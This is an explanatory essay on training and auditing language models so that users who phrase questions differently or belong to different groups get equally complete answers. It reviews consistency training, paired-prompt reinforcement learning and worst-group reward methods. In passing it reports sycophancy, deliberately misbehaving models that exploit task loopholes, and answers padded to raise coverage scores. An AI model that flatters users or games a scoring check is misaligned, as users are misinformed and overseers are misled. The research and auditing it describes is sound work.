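*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond in the same way to prompts that differ only in something irrelevant. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, describe a simple version. The model answers a clean prompt, and the developers then train it to give that same answer when the prompt also contains a misleading cue, such as the user's wrong guess. The quantity to minimize is:

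loss = −log P(answer to the clean prompt | prompt with the cue)

This made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to agree with users' mistakes. The target answers should come from the model being trained, because answers from an older model gave worse results in almost every comparison.

To close an informativeness gap, a developer could train the model on the plainly worded question, using the answer to the technical version as the target. That would also teach the model to answer plain questions in technical language, so someone should first rewrite each target in everyday words and check that it still makes every point.

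The answer a model is trained to match also has to be good. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods to 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced some faults, such as exploiting loopholes in a task, but every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. This result probably differs from that of Irpan and colleagues because these models started out sycophantic. A model that leaves the emergency symptoms out of both answers is already consistent, and consistency training could make the omission harder to remove.

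The pairs also need checking for unintended differences. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 9,450 prompts that varied race, gender and age. In 91% of the groups of prompts that shared a gender and age, the prompts differed in more than the race term. Training on pairs like these could teach a model to ignore real differences between questions.

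### Compare the scores, not the words

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), Demir, Shen and colleagues, a team mostly from Meta, tested four ways of using matched pairs during reinforcement learning. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in gender (female or male) or race (Black or white), and trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Their first method makes the model predict the same next words for both prompts. The second scores each answer under both prompts and averages the scores. The third pushes the average scores for the two prompts together by adjusting the reward for each answer:

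adjusted reward = ordinary reward − α × (average for this prompt − average for its partner) × (this answer's score − average for this prompt)

If answers to one prompt in a pair average 0.90 and answers to the other average 0.70, the correction lowers the reward for an answer that scores 1.00 on the first prompt by α × 0.20 × 0.10. It raises the reward for an answer that scores 0.80 on the second prompt by the same amount. Half of the correction therefore pushes the model towards worse answers to the first prompt, although the ordinary reward is still higher for better answers.

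Another weakness of the third method is that a reward model's scores for different prompts may not be comparable, because it learns only to rank answers to the same prompt. Demir and colleagues found that their reward model scored identical answers higher when the prompt mentioned a man or a white person. Their fourth method solves this by swapping the words for gender or race in one answer and then scoring both answers under the same prompt. A checklist would avoid the problem more simply, since a core point counts the same however the user asks.

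Ordinary reinforcement learning made the answers better overall but less equal. Three model judges rated whether both people got the same substance, whether the answers assumed the same ability, whether the tone matched, and whether the model avoided needless comments on identity. All four ratings fell. This is the closest published evidence that preference training can widen the gap in how much different users are told, but it is indirect, because two answers can differ in substance and still be equally complete.

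All four methods slowed the growth of the bias, but none stopped it. The fourth kept the answers most alike. On prompts that mentioned no group, all four earned about the same reward as ordinary training, but that comparison can't show whether the better-served group lost anything.

Results from the first method also show why multiple-choice tests are not enough. The model trained with it did well on them, but its longer answers to different users started out similar and then diverged as the model added remarks about the user's identity.

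### Give more weight to the worst-served group

Ordinary preference training may barely capture what a small group of users wants. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a single reward model on two groups of simulated users with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, this fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

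Their remedy has three steps. They sort users into groups with similar preferences, train a reward model for each group, and then repeatedly find the group with the lowest average reward and update the assistant to raise it:

choose the model that maximizes the lowest group's average reward − β × drift

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted cheerful film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training made the reviews cheerful but long, while the worst-group method made them cheerful and short. In a larger test, answers from the worst-group method beat the original model's 57.5% of the time for one group and 60% for the other, compared with 55% and 45% for ordinary training with a ten-to-one majority. GPT-4 simulated the users and judged the answers, using only 50 test prompts.

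Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, shift the weights gradually instead of switching to the worst group. A simplified version of their rule is:

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(step size × group's loss)

The loss is high when the model does badly for a group. If formal and plain writers start with equal weights and have losses of 0.10 and 0.30, a step size of 2 raises the plain writers' weight from 50% to 60%. The researchers tested the method on survey opinions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and it improved results for the worst-served group. They warn that it offers little advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty, and can lower average performance. Another setting lets developers balance average performance against results for the worst-served group.

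Developers should adapt both methods before using them in an assistant that answers medical questions. Ramesh and colleagues add the user's group to the prompt, which makes sense for predicting national opinions but would give a medical assistant information it should ignore. Developers can use group labels to calculate the weights without including the labels in the prompt.

The choice of reward matters even more, because maximizing plain writers' approval could widen the information gap. The worst-group rule should therefore use checklist scores.

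### What the tests measured

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) trains the reward model itself to predict people's preferences while limiting how much its predictions differ between groups. With one version of the limit, a measure of stereotyping in Gemma 2 2B's answers to ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

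| Study | Training method | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Ratings from different groups | Toxicity and emotional awareness |
| Prabhune and colleagues | Reward for equal information | Entropy, a poor measure of informativeness |
| Irpan and colleagues | Consistency training | Sycophancy and resistance to harmful requests |
| Demir and colleagues | Rewards compared across pairs | Fairness tests; sameness of substance and tone |
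| Chakraborty and colleagues | Worst-group reward | Sentiment, length and simulated preferences |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Adaptive group weights | Survey opinions |
| Choi and colleagues | Limits on the reward model | Stereotypes and toxicity |

None of these studies scored answers against a list of points that users needed. Other work on consistency has the same limitation. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) lists sycophancy, resistance to harmful requests and stability of persona as the existing uses of consistency training. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses matched dialect pairs, but it trains models to give both writers the same ratings on 12 personality traits. Developers can use these methods, but they can't assume the results will carry over to how much assistants tell different users.

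### Exempt the allowed reasons

Training a model to tell every user exactly the same things would remove useful tailoring, such as separate advice for pregnant users, and would override requests for short answers. It could also stop the model from correcting one user's dangerous misunderstanding because the other user in the pair didn't need the correction.

Demir and colleagues avoid this by giving each pair one of three labels: both people should get the same response, they need different ones, or either would be acceptable. To mark a pair as needing different responses, the labeler must name the content that should differ. In a further experiment with all three kinds of pair, they applied their methods only to pairs that should get the same response, and the model still answered well when the responses needed to differ.

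*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test without any training. A model checks whether removing a stated identity would change the information needed to answer the question. If not, the program removes the identity before the assistant answers. On a benchmark that rewards finding every meaning of an ambiguous question, this reduced differences between 18 identities by an average of 73%. The differences were small to begin with, and the benchmark covered stated identities rather than writing styles. But the same test could help developers label training pairs.

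The labels need care because Choi and colleagues also let developers name one characteristic that may legitimately affect the answer, and they give education as an example. Adjusting for education may be reasonable in a tutoring program, but for medical questions it would permit the gap that this kind of training should remove.

A finer rule can treat core points and other points differently. One possibility, which still needs testing, is to subtract this penalty from the reward for the less complete answer in each pair:

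penalty = λ × (*a* × shortfall in core points + *b* × shortfall in other points)

A shortfall is the amount by which the answer's coverage falls below its partner's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The developer sets *a* and *b* to 1 or 0 according to how the prompts differ:

| Difference between the prompts | *a* (core) | *b* (other) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or plain wording | 1 | 1 |
| First name | 1 | 1 |
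| A request for a short answer | 1 | 0 |
| A stated job as a nurse | 1 | 0 |
| A misunderstanding by one user | 1 | 0 |
| Pregnancy | 0 | 0 |

The pregnant user needs a separate checklist, and the user with the misunderstanding needs an extra item for correcting it. The penalty never lowers the reward for the more complete answer, so the model can't increase its reward by making that answer worse.

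### Check the model before release

The people who trained the model shouldn't choose the test, and they shouldn't see its questions. A reasonable release check has six parts.

1. **New questions and new signals.** If training used formal and plain wording, the test should include spelling mistakes, a dialect and questions that real people wrote. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) offers a useful control. Its researchers asked each question on behalf of 100 different invented people, and then 100 times on behalf of the same person to measure chance variation. They compared answers by overall similarity of meaning, which could easily miss one absent warning, so an auditor should keep the design and score a checklist.

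2. **A floor for each group as well as a limit on the gap.** With a floor of 0.78 and a maximum gap of 0.05, only model 2 passes. A limit on the gap alone would also pass model 3. For core points, the developer should add a rule that no group may do worse than it did with the previous model. Applied to every point, that rule would reject model 2 as a replacement for model 1.

3. **Several turns.** The test should score the first answer and then the whole conversation after one and three follow-up questions. A model may close the gap in its first answer and reopen it by giving some users thinner replies later.

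4. **Memory switched on.** The auditor should repeat the test with a stored job, age and earlier conversation, because a model that handles an isolated question fairly may still shorten its answer when its notes suggest that the user is a beginner.

5. **Real users.** The developer can randomly assign people with different levels of education to the old or new model, then test whether they know what to do next. The questions should cover the core points, and each group needs enough people to reveal a difference that matters.

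6. **A repeat after every update.** A new model, system prompt or memory feature can each bring the gap back. Some questions should stay secret, since published ones can end up in training data.

Two failures are likely enough to plan for. Answers may become longer without becoming more informative. If answers to plain writers grow from 120 to 190 words while coverage rises only from 0.70 to 0.72, the model has mostly learned to pad. The improvement may also apply only to the wording used in training. A gap of 0.02 on rewordings used in training and 0.15 on new ones would mean the model had learned to recognize the rewordings it was trained on.

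Other failures are harder to see in a coverage score. The model may add unrequested remarks about identity, as it did in the experiments by Demir and colleagues. It may squeeze every core point into one dense paragraph, which raises coverage but not comprehension. Or it may close the gap between plain and formal English but open one for people who write in a second language. The release check should therefore include a few groups left out of training, and someone should read a sample of the answers in full.
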